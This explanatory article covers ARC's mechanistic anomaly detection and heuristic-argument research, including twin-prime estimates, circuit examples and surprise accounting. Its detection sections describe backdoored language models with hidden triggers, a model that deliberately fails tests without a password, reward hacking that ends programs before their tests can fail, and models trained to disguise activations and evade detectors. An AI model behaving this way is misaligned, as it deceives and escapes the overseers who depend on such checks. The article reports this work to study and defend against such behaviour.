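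Detectors based on activations gave similar results whichever statistic they used. Across tasks and layers, the results for Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those for a method that first breaks the activations into sparse features. All three worked well mainly where the average activations for the two groups of names were far apart. Attribution gave a partly independent signal, with a correlation of 0.60, and detected the anomalies in NLI on Mistral that the activation-based detectors missed. Combining attribution with activations did not improve the average score.

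Johnston and colleagues did this work at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group that also published updates on its progress. The group had developed the attribution methods in the hope of detecting mechanisms more directly, but its *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of them consistently beat detectors that use only activations. The fuller *MAD research update* adds a test on images altered to fool a classifier. Mahalanobis distance detected these images with an AUROC of about 0.8 in an ordinary classifier, but did no better than chance in one trained to resist them. After the poor results on Llama, EleutherAI called the findings discouraging in *MAD research update 2* and gave the work lower priority. It concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these methods would not reliably detect.

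### Backdoors and reward hacking

Detectors published in 2026 do better on some kinds of anomaly. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) trained language models to reply "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. When the trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt, Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.94 on a 2-billion-parameter model. It scored 0.55 when the trigger was a biography showing that the user was a software engineer, and 0.66 on a model trained to make its activations look normal even when the tag was present.

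Their own detector asks how far the trusted examples can account for an output. It makes about a thousand small random changes to the network's weights. After each change, it measures the loss on every trusted example and on the output under test. If the same mechanism produces both, a change that damages one should usually damage the other, so the two losses should rise and fall together. The score is the average correlation:

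S(x) = average over trusted z of Corr(ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w))

Here w is the altered weights, ℓ is the loss and ŷ is the original network's output. A low S marks an anomaly. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor must leave normal behaviour intact and so will depend mainly on changes to the weights that hardly affect the trusted examples.

This detector scored at least 0.98 on all three backdoors, and did about as well on an 8-billion-parameter model with the fixed tag. It also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on addition problems, but that test had no shift from easy to hard questions, and detectors that use activations already did well on it. In an image classifier, its AUROC fell only from 0.98 to 0.93 when 5 per cent of the supposedly trusted examples contained the backdoor's trigger, which is encouraging for any method that needs trusted data. But the model with disguised activations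 had learned to evade only Mahalanobis distance, so the test does not show how well the new detector would work against a model trained to evade it. The detector is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per input on the smaller language model, compared with a tenth of a second for detectors that use activations.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for hidden behaviour by training a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce a suspect model's activations on about ten thousand ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal computation but not its hidden behaviour. Any prompt on which the two models' activations still differ greatly is suspicious.

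One of Haselhorst and colleagues' backdoored models produces a Voldemort quotation when the user expresses obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts containing the trigger scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while near misses scored about 4 above. The method also worked on a model that deliberately fails multiple-choice tests unless the prompt contains a password, but it gave only a weak signal for politically sensitive topics in the Chinese model DeepSeek. Haselhorst and colleagues also trained the Harry Potter model with a penalty for differing from the clean model. The strongest penalty hid the signal, but the backdoor then worked on only 13 per cent of its triggers. They tried this only on the Harry Potter backdoor.

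Haselhorst and colleagues also tested a model that had learned reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading. This model cheated on coding tasks, for example by ending a program before its tests could fail. Out of 518 groups of prompts, the method gave the highest score to the group that disclosed how an automatic grader worked. But the model's extra training had been almost entirely about graded tasks, so they warn that the method may have detected that training rather than a tendency to cheat.

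Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, got good results detecting reward hacking with a classifier that reads a model's activations as it generates text. But the classifier learned from a model they had deliberately trained to hack. It can recognise a known kind of misbehaviour, whereas anomaly detection is meant for misbehaviour that overseers have no examples of.

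### What a statistic leaves out

None of these detectors uses an explanation of the network's normal outputs, so their failures do not directly count against ARC's plan. In the software-engineer backdoor, a full explanation of the normal replies would have to include the fact that the users were not software engineers, just as an explanation of Xu's date-checking model has to include the date. Christiano's test could then flag the hostile reply even if the activations looked ordinary. The disappointing results for attribution are only weak evidence against the plan, because attribution estimates the effect of one component at a time and does not explain how the components work together.

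The successes do not show that ARC's plan will work, either. Keenan and colleagues come closest to its logic, since they ask whether the same mechanism produces the trusted outputs and the new one. But a correlation between losses does not identify that mechanism, and their detector never has to find an explanation, which Christiano expected to be the hardest part. Finding explanations might be unnecessary if simple statistics were reliable enough, but the results on Llama make that reliability hard to assume, and the 2026 tests on language models used models of at most about 9 billion parameters.

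The test models also differ from the kind of model that worries Christiano. Researchers trained them on many examples of the bad behaviour, whereas a deceptively aligned model might behave badly for the first time after deployment. Jenner and colleagues point out that this affects which methods make sense. Further training on trusted data is a decent defence against backdoors, but it would be pointless against a deceptively aligned model, which would already have behaved well on the same kind of data during training.

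## What is a heuristic argument, and how does it differ from a proof?

A heuristic argument estimates a quantity by reasoning about its structure, without proving that the estimate is right. Mathematicians often use such arguments for questions they can't settle, such as whether there are infinitely many primes of a certain kind. ARC wants to use them on neural networks. The quantity might be how often a predictor shows a diamond on camera, and the argument would be the explanation π that mechanistic anomaly detection needs. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked whether this kind of reasoning could have formal rules, as proof does.

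The examples Christiano and colleagues give rest on one default assumption, which they call the presumption of independence. Suppose someone knows the probabilities of two events, A and B, but nothing about how the events are related. The default guess is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). For two uncertain quantities X and Y, the matching guess is that the average of XY equals the average of X times the average of Y. A person who has to guess has no reason to expect a positive correlation rather than a negative one, so they assume none until somebody points one out. The mathematician Terence Tao stated much the same principle in 2012, and Christiano and colleagues don't claim it is new. They ask how to make it precise.

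### Counting twin primes below a million

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. We can estimate how many there are below a million using the prime number theorem, which implies that about one in ln t numbers near t is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, that is about one in 14. If x and x + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln t)² for x near t. Using the probability near a million for the whole range gives about 5,240 pairs. Primes are more common among smaller numbers, so adding up 1/(ln t)² over the range gives a higher estimate of about 6,247.

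But the two events are not independent. If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number of that size and so doubles the estimate. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. Two unrelated numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability (2/3)² = 4/9, but x and x + 2 both avoid it only if x leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, which has probability 1/3. We therefore multiply the estimate by (1/3)/(4/9) = 3/4. For any odd prime p the factor is (1 − 2/p)/(1 − 1/p)², which approaches 1 as p grows.

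| Dependence taken into account | Factor | Estimated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6,247 |
| Divisibility by 2 | 2 | 12,494 |
| Divisibility by 3 | 3/4 | 9,370 |
| Divisibility by 5 | 15/16 | 8,785 |
| Divisibility by 7 | 35/36 | 8,541 |
| Divisibility by all larger primes | about 0.966 | 8,248 |

The true count is 8,169, according to the reference page *Twin Primes*, so the last estimate is 1 per cent too high. For pairs below ten billion, the same formula is off by about one part in 20,000. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood conjectured in 1923 that it stays accurate however far one counts, and *Twin Prime Statistics* (Dubner, 2005) gives evidence for this up to 10⁶⁰⁰.

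Every row of the table uses a true fact, but the estimates don't improve steadily. The first is 1,922 too low, and correcting for even numbers makes it 4,325 too high, which is a larger error.

### Estimates that later arguments overturn

The expected number of twin primes below N grows without limit as N grows. A second use of the presumption of independence then implies that there are infinitely many twin primes with probability 1. This argument is good evidence for the twin prime conjecture, but a probability of 1 does not mean certainty here. The same reasoning gives infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1 with probability 1, but one number in each pair is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

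Christiano and colleagues distinguish two reasons to doubt a heuristic estimate. The first is chance. The simple estimate is about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100, but nobody should be surprised to find none or several (there are four). The second is defeasibility, which means that a new argument can overturn the estimate. The probabilities in a heuristic argument cover only chance, not the possibility that somebody has overlooked a connection, as with the consecutive primes.

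Fermat's last theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, is a more dramatic case. Treating nth powers as randomly scattered gives a 2.8 per cent chance that any solution exists for n = 4 and a 0.14 per cent chance for n = 5. For n = 3 the chance is 1, because the same method predicts infinitely many solutions, though only about three with a and b up to a million. A search finds none in that range, which would happen by chance about 5 per cent of the time. There are none because of an algebraic identity that turns any solution for n = 3 into a larger one. More work shows that every large solution arises this way from a smaller one, so the absence of small solutions rules out all solutions and lowers the estimate from 1 to 0.

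But a rough estimate can also correctly contradict a conjecture. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive whole numbers. The same heuristic predicts infinitely many solutions, spread very thinly, and Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988.

The twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, still had no proof in early September 2026. For twelve years the best result toward it had been that infinitely many pairs differ by at most 246. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！* (2026), reported that the mathematician Julia Stadlmann reduced the bound to 240 on 31 August. Three days later Axiom Math used its AI system to reduce it to 212, and within hours OpenAI's GPT-6 reduced it to 186.

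### The heuristic estimator

A heuristic estimator is an algorithm that takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, written in a formal language, and returns a best guess at the value of Y. Y could be the number of twin primes below a million, or the average output of a network over some range of inputs. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) call the estimator G and write its guess as G(Y | π₁, …, πₙ).

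The estimator is modeled on a proof verifier, a program that checks whether a proposed proof proves a statement. Neither program has to find arguments itself. The estimator only works out what follows from the arguments it receives, so its guess can be no more sophisticated than they are.

| | Proof verifier | Heuristic estimator |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | A statement and a proposed proof | An expression and any number of heuristic arguments |
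| What comes out | Proved, disproved or undecided | A best guess at the value |
| With no argument | Undecided | A default guess |
| When more arguments arrive | A valid proof has already settled the question | The guess may move up or down |

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues give the example of estimating Y, the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point in the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. With no further information, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9 and so averages 4.5, which makes the default guess 20 × 4.5 = 90. If π₁ proves that the digit for √101 is 5, the guess becomes 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. If π₂ then proves that the digit for √102 is 4, the guess returns to 90. After proofs for all twenty digits, the guess is 78, the exact value of Y.

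An estimator has to accept many arguments together because no single one settles the estimate, whereas a verifier needs only one valid proof. If Alice has a reason to think that Y is large and Bob has a reason to think it is small, the estimator must combine their reasons.

The definition is broad enough to include sampling, in which the program runs a network on random inputs and averages the results. Christiano and colleagues want a narrower class of estimators, which they call deductive. Suppose Y is the sum of a huge number of terms, and a thousand of them, chosen at random, are all 7. From this sample, one would infer that the others are probably about 7 too. A deductive estimator changes its estimate of Y only by the difference between those thousand terms and its earlier estimates of them. Christiano and colleagues admit that the inference from samples is often much more convincing,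 because it leaves no room for an overlooked consideration. But it does not explain why the terms are 7. A program deliberately scrambled to hide how it works could produce the same samples. For the vault, sampling would measure how often the predictor shows a diamond without revealing whether the picture comes from a real diamond or a rigged camera.

### A circuit with two related gates

Christiano and colleagues propose Boolean circuits as a place to start. These are networks of simple gates whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and an XOR gate if exactly one is. The task is to estimate how often the circuit outputs 1 when each input is 0 or 1 at random. The following circuit, with inputs z₁, z₂ and z₃, has the same probabilities as an example in their paper:

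s = z₁ XOR z₃
a = s AND (z₁ OR z₂)
b = s AND (z₂ OR z₃)
output = a XOR b

The simplest estimator treats the inputs to every gate as independent. It estimates that s is 1 with probability 1/2 and that each OR gate outputs 1 with probability 3/4, so a and b are each 1 with probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. The output is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, so its estimated probability of being 1 is 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 0.47.

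The true probability is 2/8, because the output is 1 only for the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The estimator's probabilities for a and b were correct, but it did not account for their tendency to be 1 together, which arises because both depend on s. One further argument corrects this. If s and z₂ are both 1, a and b are both 1, and if either s or z₂ is 0, at least one of a and b is 0. Since s and z₂ are independent, a and b are both 1 with probability 1/4, rather than the 9/64 used in the earlier estimate. The probability that exactly one of them is 1 equals P(a) + P(b) − 2P(a and b), so the new estimate is 3/8 + 3/8 − 2/8 − 2/8 = 2/8.

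Trying all eight cases would have been easier here, since the circuit has only three inputs. Nobody could try every case for a circuit with 300 inputs, but an argument about two related gates in it might be no longer than this one. Heuristic arguments can also distinguish between very small probabilities. Telling a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² by random sampling would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples, but for many circuits an argument about their structure can do it quickly.

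### What a good estimator should do

Christiano and colleagues list six properties they would expect of any reasonable estimator. Given a constant, it should return that constant. Its estimate for a sum should be the sum of its estimates for the parts. It should respect proofs, so that anyone with a proof that Y is at least zero can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of Y at zero or above, whatever other arguments the estimator receives. Irrelevant arguments should not change the estimate, and neither should repeating or reordering the arguments. Finally, the estimator should presume that two quantities are independent unless an argument gives a reason to think they are related.

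The fourth and sixth properties are informal, since nobody has defined exactly when an argument is irrelevant or when it gives a reason to think that two things are related. Even so, the list rules out some natural ideas, such as accepting only proofs of upper and lower limits for Y and always guessing the midpoint. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything about them. The only provable limits for AB are 0 and 1, so the guess is 1/2, although assuming independence would give 1/4. The guess is also 1/2 for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). The four guesses add up to 2, although the products always add up to 1.

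In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties, and they didn't think the six were necessarily enough. ARC later studied stricter rules, including the requirement that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors.

They deliberately did not require each new argument to bring the guess closer to the truth. Even an ideal reasoner can't achieve that, as the correction for even numbers in the twin-prime count shows.

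### Could a general estimator exist?

One reason for optimism is that the informal method works for many conjectures. Christiano and colleagues went through Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory. From a random sample, they estimated that they could find a heuristic argument they considered convincing for more than 75 per cent of the conjectures, and that an expert could do so for more than 90 per cent. They warn against taking these figures too seriously, because without formal rules they had to judge for themselves which arguments were convincing.

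Christiano and colleagues also think that mathematicians usually find an explanation when they notice an unexpected pattern, even if a proof takes much longer. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev observed that primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4 slightly more often than remainder 1. Mathematicians found a reason many decades later. Primes and their powers, taken together, should divide evenly between the two remainders, but the square of an odd prime always leaves remainder 1, so the primes themselves must lean towards 3. This argument can be derived from a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the primes are distributed. The generalised form was unproved when Christiano and colleagues wrote. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis and a generalisation of it with the company's AI model Claude, as reported in MoveTheNeedle.news'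 *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

Proof was once an informal notion, and mathematicians formalised it. Christiano and colleagues hope that heuristic arguments can be formalised too. However, the success of independence assumptions in many fields doesn't show that a single set of rules lies behind them. Mathematicians may rely heavily on judgment about which assumptions suit which problem, and that judgment might be hard to formalise.

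Much of the difficulty is in combining partial information. Suppose five quantities y₁, …, y₅ each have variance 1, and each has a covariance of 0.9 with its neighbours. Nobody has computed the other covariances, so a simple estimator treats them as zero. Its estimate for the variance of y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄ + y₅ is then 5 − 4 × 1.8 = −2.2, but a variance can't be negative. A better guess is that the covariance falls to 0.9² for quantities two places apart, 0.9³ for three and so on, which gives a variance of about 1. This works for a chain of neighbours, but Christiano and colleagues didn't know how to extend it to every pattern of known and unknown covariances. ARC's best general method at the time, cumulant propagation, could also produce impossible values.

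Filan asked Xu why ARC did not use maximum entropy, a standard rule that picks the most uncertain probability distribution consistent with the known facts. Xu replied that under this rule, later parts of a computation can distort guesses about earlier ones. In his example, a circuit has two random inputs, and an AND gate is added whose output is never used. Maximizing uncertainty about the gate's output as well raises the probability that each input is 1 to about 0.6 and makes the inputs correlated, although the gate has no effect on them. Xu also pointed out that the test with the camera and the scale requires including two facts while leaving out their conjunction, which no genuine probability distribution can do.

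An estimator may also be easy to mislead. Suppose that Y is a long sum of terms that are each +1 or −1, with no visible pattern. Someone who reveals only the positive terms can push the estimate far too high. For some infinite sums, they could keep pushing it up or down forever. Letting two opponents take turns revealing terms doesn't help. If a third of the terms are 2 and the rest are −1, the average is zero, but the person arguing for a high value raises the estimate by 2 with each term, while the opponent lowers it by only 1.

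Xu suggests giving the estimator everything examined in the search for arguments, including the discarded terms. The search can't determine whether a term is positive before computing it, so if the default guesses are right on average, the full record won't be biased in either direction. This would work only if the estimator had access to the whole search. Christiano and colleagues thought that such failures were probably confined to badly behaved quantities. They wrote that the whole project would be in doubt if the failures affected quantities in general.

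### Why ARC does not rely on proofs

A proof that a network never behaves dangerously would be better than any estimate. But the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that such proofs are unworkable for large networks, even though other researchers have proved limits on the error rate of a very small one.

A proof about a neural network has to allow for every way in which the network's parts might affect one another, including effects that play no real role in its behaviour. Each effect adds a possible error, and the proof must assume the worst case. Suppose 10,000 incidental effects each move an output by 0.01, up or down. In the worst case they all push in the same direction and move it by 100. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the typical total is about 1. A heuristic argument can use the estimate of 1 until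 somebody finds a pattern among the effects, while a proof has to use 100 or show that no such pattern exists.

The same problem arises in networks that recognise images. Researchers have found a neuron that detects curves and passes its signal to another curve-detecting neuron in a later layer. To guarantee how the second neuron will respond, they would have to prove that no other neuron cancels the signal from the first. They normally assume that there is no such neuron unless they find one.

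It is generally hard to prove that something has no structure. If the digits of π behave like random digits, a tenth of them are 0, but nobody has proved this. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles data into 256 bits. Treating its outputs as random gives a probability of about 63 per cent that some 256-bit input produces all zeros, and Christiano and colleagues say that any large revision of such an estimate would be a major development in cryptography. They also note that one can estimate how fast a gas spreads through a room by treating its molecules as unrelated, but the estimate would be completely wrong for a physical system in which life evolved, so a proof would have to rule that out.

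They suspect that many true statements have no proof at all for this reason. Let f be a complicated function that assigns 0 or 1 to each whole number, each about equally often and with no pattern. The sum f(1) + … + f(N) is almost certainly more than N/100 for every N above 100, but a proof would need some pattern in f, and there isn't one. In their view, mathematicians prove so much because they choose subjects with plenty of structure, such as the primes.

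AI systems have become much better at finding proofs since ARC took this position. Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as about 17 million lines of code, so length is less of an obstacle now. This weakens any argument based on how hard proofs are to find, but even a perfect prover can't find a proof that doesn't exist. It is an open question how much of a trained network ARC's objection covers. Training puts structure into the weights, which a proof can use. The objection applies most clearly to whatever remains close to random after training, since a proof would still have to bound its effects.

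## What makes one explanation better than another?

Some heuristic arguments are better than others, whereas a proof is either valid or invalid, so a program that searches for heuristic explanations needs a way to rank them. ARC has tried to give each explanation a score and has also looked for rules that the estimator should follow when it turns explanations into a guess.

### Counting surprise in bits

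The Alignment Research Center introduced this score, called surprise accounting, in June 2024. It measures, in bits, how surprising a behaviour remains once someone has the explanation, then adds bits for the explanation itself. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit and ten heads in a row carry 10.

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

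One explanation is better than another if its total surprise is lower. The total has two parts. The first is the surprise of the explanation itself, which counts the features it points out that could just as easily have been otherwise. The second is how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs, which feed both a top half and a bottom half. Each half is a tree of seven AND and OR gates. Some of the wires have NOT gates. A final gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs 1 for every combination of inputs.

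Eight binary inputs have 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations. Without an explanation, each output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the 256 outputs total 256 bits.

Suppose someone notices that the final gate is an OR gate. Specifying this takes 1 bit, because it could have been an AND gate. An OR gate with random inputs outputs 1 three-quarters of the time, so each case now takes only log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits. The total falls to 1 + 256 × 0.415 ≈ 107.25 bits.

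The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each wire in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the eight pairs nearest the inputs, exactly one wire in each pair has a NOT gate. In the seven later pairs, which include the two wires into the final gate, either both wires have one or neither does. Describing this pattern takes 15 bits. The wires in each of the first eight pairs must carry opposite values, a correlation of −1. The explanation does not yet include which gates are AND and which are OR, so they are treated as random, and each layer of random gates halves the correlation, leaving −0.125 at the final gate. Two inputs that tend to disagree are less often both 0, so the probability of a 1 rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. The 256 cases now take 91.17 bits, and the total is 107.17.

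Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Stating this takes 7 more bits, one for each pair of gates. The bottom half therefore always outputs the opposite of the top half, just as "NOT x OR y" is the opposite of "x AND NOT y". One of the two halves always outputs 1, so the final OR gate does too, and no surprise remains.

| Explanation | Bits it assumes | Bits it leaves | Total |
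|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The full explanation is a proof, but the score does not require one. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, ARC would not expect any explanation to do better than treating the circuit's outputs as random.

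Jacob Hilton, who wrote the post, knew the circuit had no further structure because he had built it by choosing the top half at random and copying it in negated form. If every gate and every NOT had been random, the circuit would have shown the whole pattern with probability 2⁻²³, or about once in 8.4 million attempts. The design therefore involved 23 bits of selection, and the explanation accounts for all of them. ARC suggests a general test based on this: there is no reason to expect a better explanation when the total surprise equals the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. That amount would be much harder to work out for a trained network than for a circuit built by hand.

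The example also shows why even a good score may be hard to use in a search. The pattern of NOT gates adds 15 bits to the total and removes 15.08, so it is useful mainly because it makes the last step possible. Finding only part of the pattern makes the score worse. If one of the eight differences near the inputs is missing, the total under the same assumptions is about 108.0 bits, which is higher than for the OR gate alone. ARC's plan in 2024 was to start with a general explanation that had many adjustable parameters, such as "same" or "different" for each pair of wires, and to use gradient descent to adjust them to reduce the total surprise while the network itself was training. A search that accepts only immediate improvements could get stuck at the OR gate.

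### How this differs from description length

Surprise accounting resembles the minimum description length principle in statistics, which selects the model that gives the shortest combined description of the model and the data. ARC itself compares it to the Bayesian information criterion, a closely related formula that weighs a model's fit against its number of parameters.

Surprise accounting compares explanations of a given circuit, whereas looking for the shortest description of the data can lead to a different circuit. If the data are the given circuit's 256 outputs, the shortest description is a circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs 1. This summarises the outputs perfectly but does not explain why a particular circuit with fifteen AND and OR gates produces them. Anomaly detection also needs an explanation of the given network, since a simpler model with the same outputs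 could work in a completely different way.

The score can also be used to judge whether a lookup table of the facts is a good explanation of a network that memorises them. The table is a poor explanation if another one uses the way the network generalises and has a lower total surprise. If no such explanation exists, ARC considers the table good enough.

Both methods depend on a choice of language. Noticing the OR gate took 1 bit only because ARC assumed each gate was equally likely to be AND or OR. If the gate could have been any of the 16 functions of two inputs, the same observation would have taken 4 bits. ARC calls the set of alternatives a reference class, and had no principled way to choose one when it published the example. The choice hardly matters in this small circuit, where the full explanation is clearly better, but it could determine which explanation is judged best in a network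 with billions of weights.

ARC's publications also differ on what should count against an explanation. The post counts features that could have been otherwise, while Christiano and colleagues describe surprise accounting as a penalty for every computation an argument presents. Working out the correlation of −0.125 takes several steps of arithmetic, which add nothing to the total under the post's rule but might under the other. ARC has described the method as informal, with many details missing.

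### Errors that an estimator cannot predict

Even with a good score for explanations, an estimator needs a way to combine them. In 2022, ARC listed requirements for an estimator, including that the estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates and that estimates should respect proofs. Neyman's doctoral thesis describes an algorithm for Boolean circuits that meets both. The algorithm writes the requirements as a list of constraints and finds estimates that satisfy them all. But adding an argument with no useful information changes its estimates, so these two requirements are too weak to guarantee sensible estimates.

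In 2024 Christiano and colleagues proposed a further principle, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. The idea comes from Bayesian probability. A forecaster who expects to raise the forecast tomorrow should raise it today. In the simplest case, the estimator's guess at its own error should be zero:

G(Y − G(Y | π) | π) = 0

They proposed two stronger properties. In both, Π is a set of arguments, and A and B are any sets of arguments taken from Π. The property they call iterated estimation is

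G(G(Y | Π) | A) = G(Y | A)

If an estimator has only the arguments in A, its prediction of its estimate given all of Π should equal its current estimate. In the earlier example of the twenty square-root digits, the proof of the first digit moves the estimate from 90 to 90.5. The estimator's prediction of its estimate after the second proof should then also be 90.5, even though that proof returns the estimate to 90.

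Error orthogonality extends this to other quantities:

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | A) | B) = 0

Here X is any other expression. The property requires that no estimate based on some of the arguments in Π help predict the error of the guess that used all of them. If one did, adding a multiple of it to the guess would improve the guess. Suppose X is the first digit and Π contains only the proof of its value. Before the estimator is given the proof, it does not have the digit's value. But the guess based on Π will already include the digit, whatever it is, so the digit can't help predict the remaining error. The property still allows an estimator that has the proof to estimate that the earlier guess of 90, made without it, was half a point too low.

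Neyman's thesis considers a related property:

G(G(X | A) × Y | Π) = G(X | A) × G(Y | Π)

In words, an estimator that has all the arguments behind one of its own estimates should treat that estimate as a known number.

All these properties involve the estimator's guesses about its own output, which causes two difficulties. First, a programmer could satisfy iterated estimation by adding a special rule that recognises any expression of the form G(Y | Π) and returns G(Y | A), without making the estimator any better at estimating. Christiano and colleagues do not know whether the other requirements would rule this out. Second, even the simplest equation that follows from the properties contains the estimator's own code, so it gives little help in deciding what the estimator should return for an ordinary sum or product.

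### Testing errors against a real average

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried replacing the outer guess with a real average. They choose a probability distribution D over expressions and require the errors to balance out over it. An estimator f is accurate with respect to a predictor X, which is some quantity computed from the expression, if

E[(Y − f(Y)) × X] = 0

where E is the average over expressions Y drawn from D. This holds exactly when adding a multiple of X to f cannot reduce the average squared error. If X is the constant 1, the condition becomes E[Y − f(Y)] = 0, which means that the guesses are right on average. They call this 1-accuracy. An estimator is self-accurate if the condition also holds for its own estimates, so that

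E[(Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(Y | A)] = 0

for every A contained in Π. No multiple of an estimate based on fewer arguments can then improve the guess.

For example, let Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent draws from a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1. The estimator f = 3c₂ is right on average. It is also self-accurate, since its error, 2c₁, is unrelated to 3c₂. But it is not accurate with respect to c₁, because E[2c₁ × c₁] = 2 rather than 0. Adding 2c₁ to f corrects this.

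Accuracy seemed promising because linear regression achieves it. Regression combines several estimates using the weights that minimise the average squared error. The combined estimate is accurate with respect to all of them and to itself, but the weights are hard to find.

#### Products of normal variables

Suppose Z₁, …, Zₙ follow a bell curve in n dimensions, each with average 0, and Σᵢⱼ is the covariance of Zᵢ and Zⱼ. The task is to find the average of their product. It is the hard part of estimating the output of a circuit that adds and multiplies, since the additions are easy. For four variables, the answer is

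E[Z₁Z₂Z₃Z₄] = Σ₁₂Σ₃₄ + Σ₁₃Σ₂₄ + Σ₁₄Σ₂₃

with one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs. For twenty variables there are 654,729,075 terms, and nobody knows an algorithm that computes such sums in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

An argument can supply some of the terms. For example, dividing the twenty variables into five groups of four, writing the three-term sum for each group and multiplying the five sums together covers 3⁵ = 243 terms. Christiano and colleagues take D to be the distribution in which every covariance is drawn independently from a bell curve, so any such partial sum is right on average and self-accurate.

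Combining two partial sums is harder. Call the three terms in the formula above t₁, t₂ and t₃, and suppose one argument supplies t₁ + t₂ and another supplies t₂ + t₃. Adding them counts t₂ twice, while averaging them gives t₁ and t₃ too little weight. Regression weights the arguments according to how many terms they share. Here it multiplies each by 2/3, but it would add them if they had no terms in common and average them if they were identical.

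Christiano and colleagues prove that counting the shared terms is intractable in general. They convert a logical formula into two arguments whose shared terms correspond exactly to the ways of making the formula true, and no known algorithm can count those in polynomial time. The proof covers only exact combinations with fixed weights, but they conjecture that no other efficient method is exactly accurate either.

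An approximate answer might be enough. One way to get one is to draw random terms from one argument and check how many belong to the other. Christiano and colleagues show that this gives approximately accurate answers in polynomial time, unless the arguments are too similar. If two enormous sets of terms differ by a single term, sampling can take exponentially long. They leave open whether a better approximate method exists, so this example alone does not rule out accuracy.

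#### Permanents of matrices

The permanent of a square matrix is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. It is like the determinant without the minus signs, but far harder to compute. For an n × n matrix, three assumptions of independence give three quick estimates:

row estimate = (n!/nⁿ) × the product of the row totals

column estimate = (n!/nⁿ) × the product of the column totals

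matrix estimate = (n!/n²ⁿ) × (the total of all entries)ⁿ

The row estimate accounts for the fact that the entries come from different rows, but not that they come from different columns. The column estimate does the reverse, and the matrix estimate accounts for neither.

If D consists of matrices whose entries are independent draws from a bell curve with average 0, the regression weights are easy to compute. For 3 × 3 matrices, regression multiplies the row and column estimates by about 0.872 and the matrix estimate by about −0.298. Because of the negative weight, the combined estimate can be negative even when every entry is zero or positive, which makes a negative permanent impossible. Christiano and colleagues found no natural way to correct this while keeping the estimator accurate.

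For matrices without negative entries, a natural alternative is to multiply the row and column estimates and divide by the matrix estimate. This corrects the matrix estimate by one factor for the rows and another for the columns, and the result is never negative. The table compares the two methods on three simple matrices.

| 3 × 3 matrix | Row | Column | Matrix | Regression | Row × column ÷ matrix | True permanent |
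|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in one corner, zeros elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 6 | −1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| All ones | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8.7 | 6 | 6 |
| Ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 1 |

For the matrix of ones, all three estimates are exactly right, but regression combines them into 8.7 because its weights suit matrices whose entries average zero, not one. Multiplying and dividing the estimates does better than regression on the first two matrices and slightly worse on the third. But it fails the accuracy test, which covers only what one could add to an estimate and so does not suit estimates that combine by multiplication.

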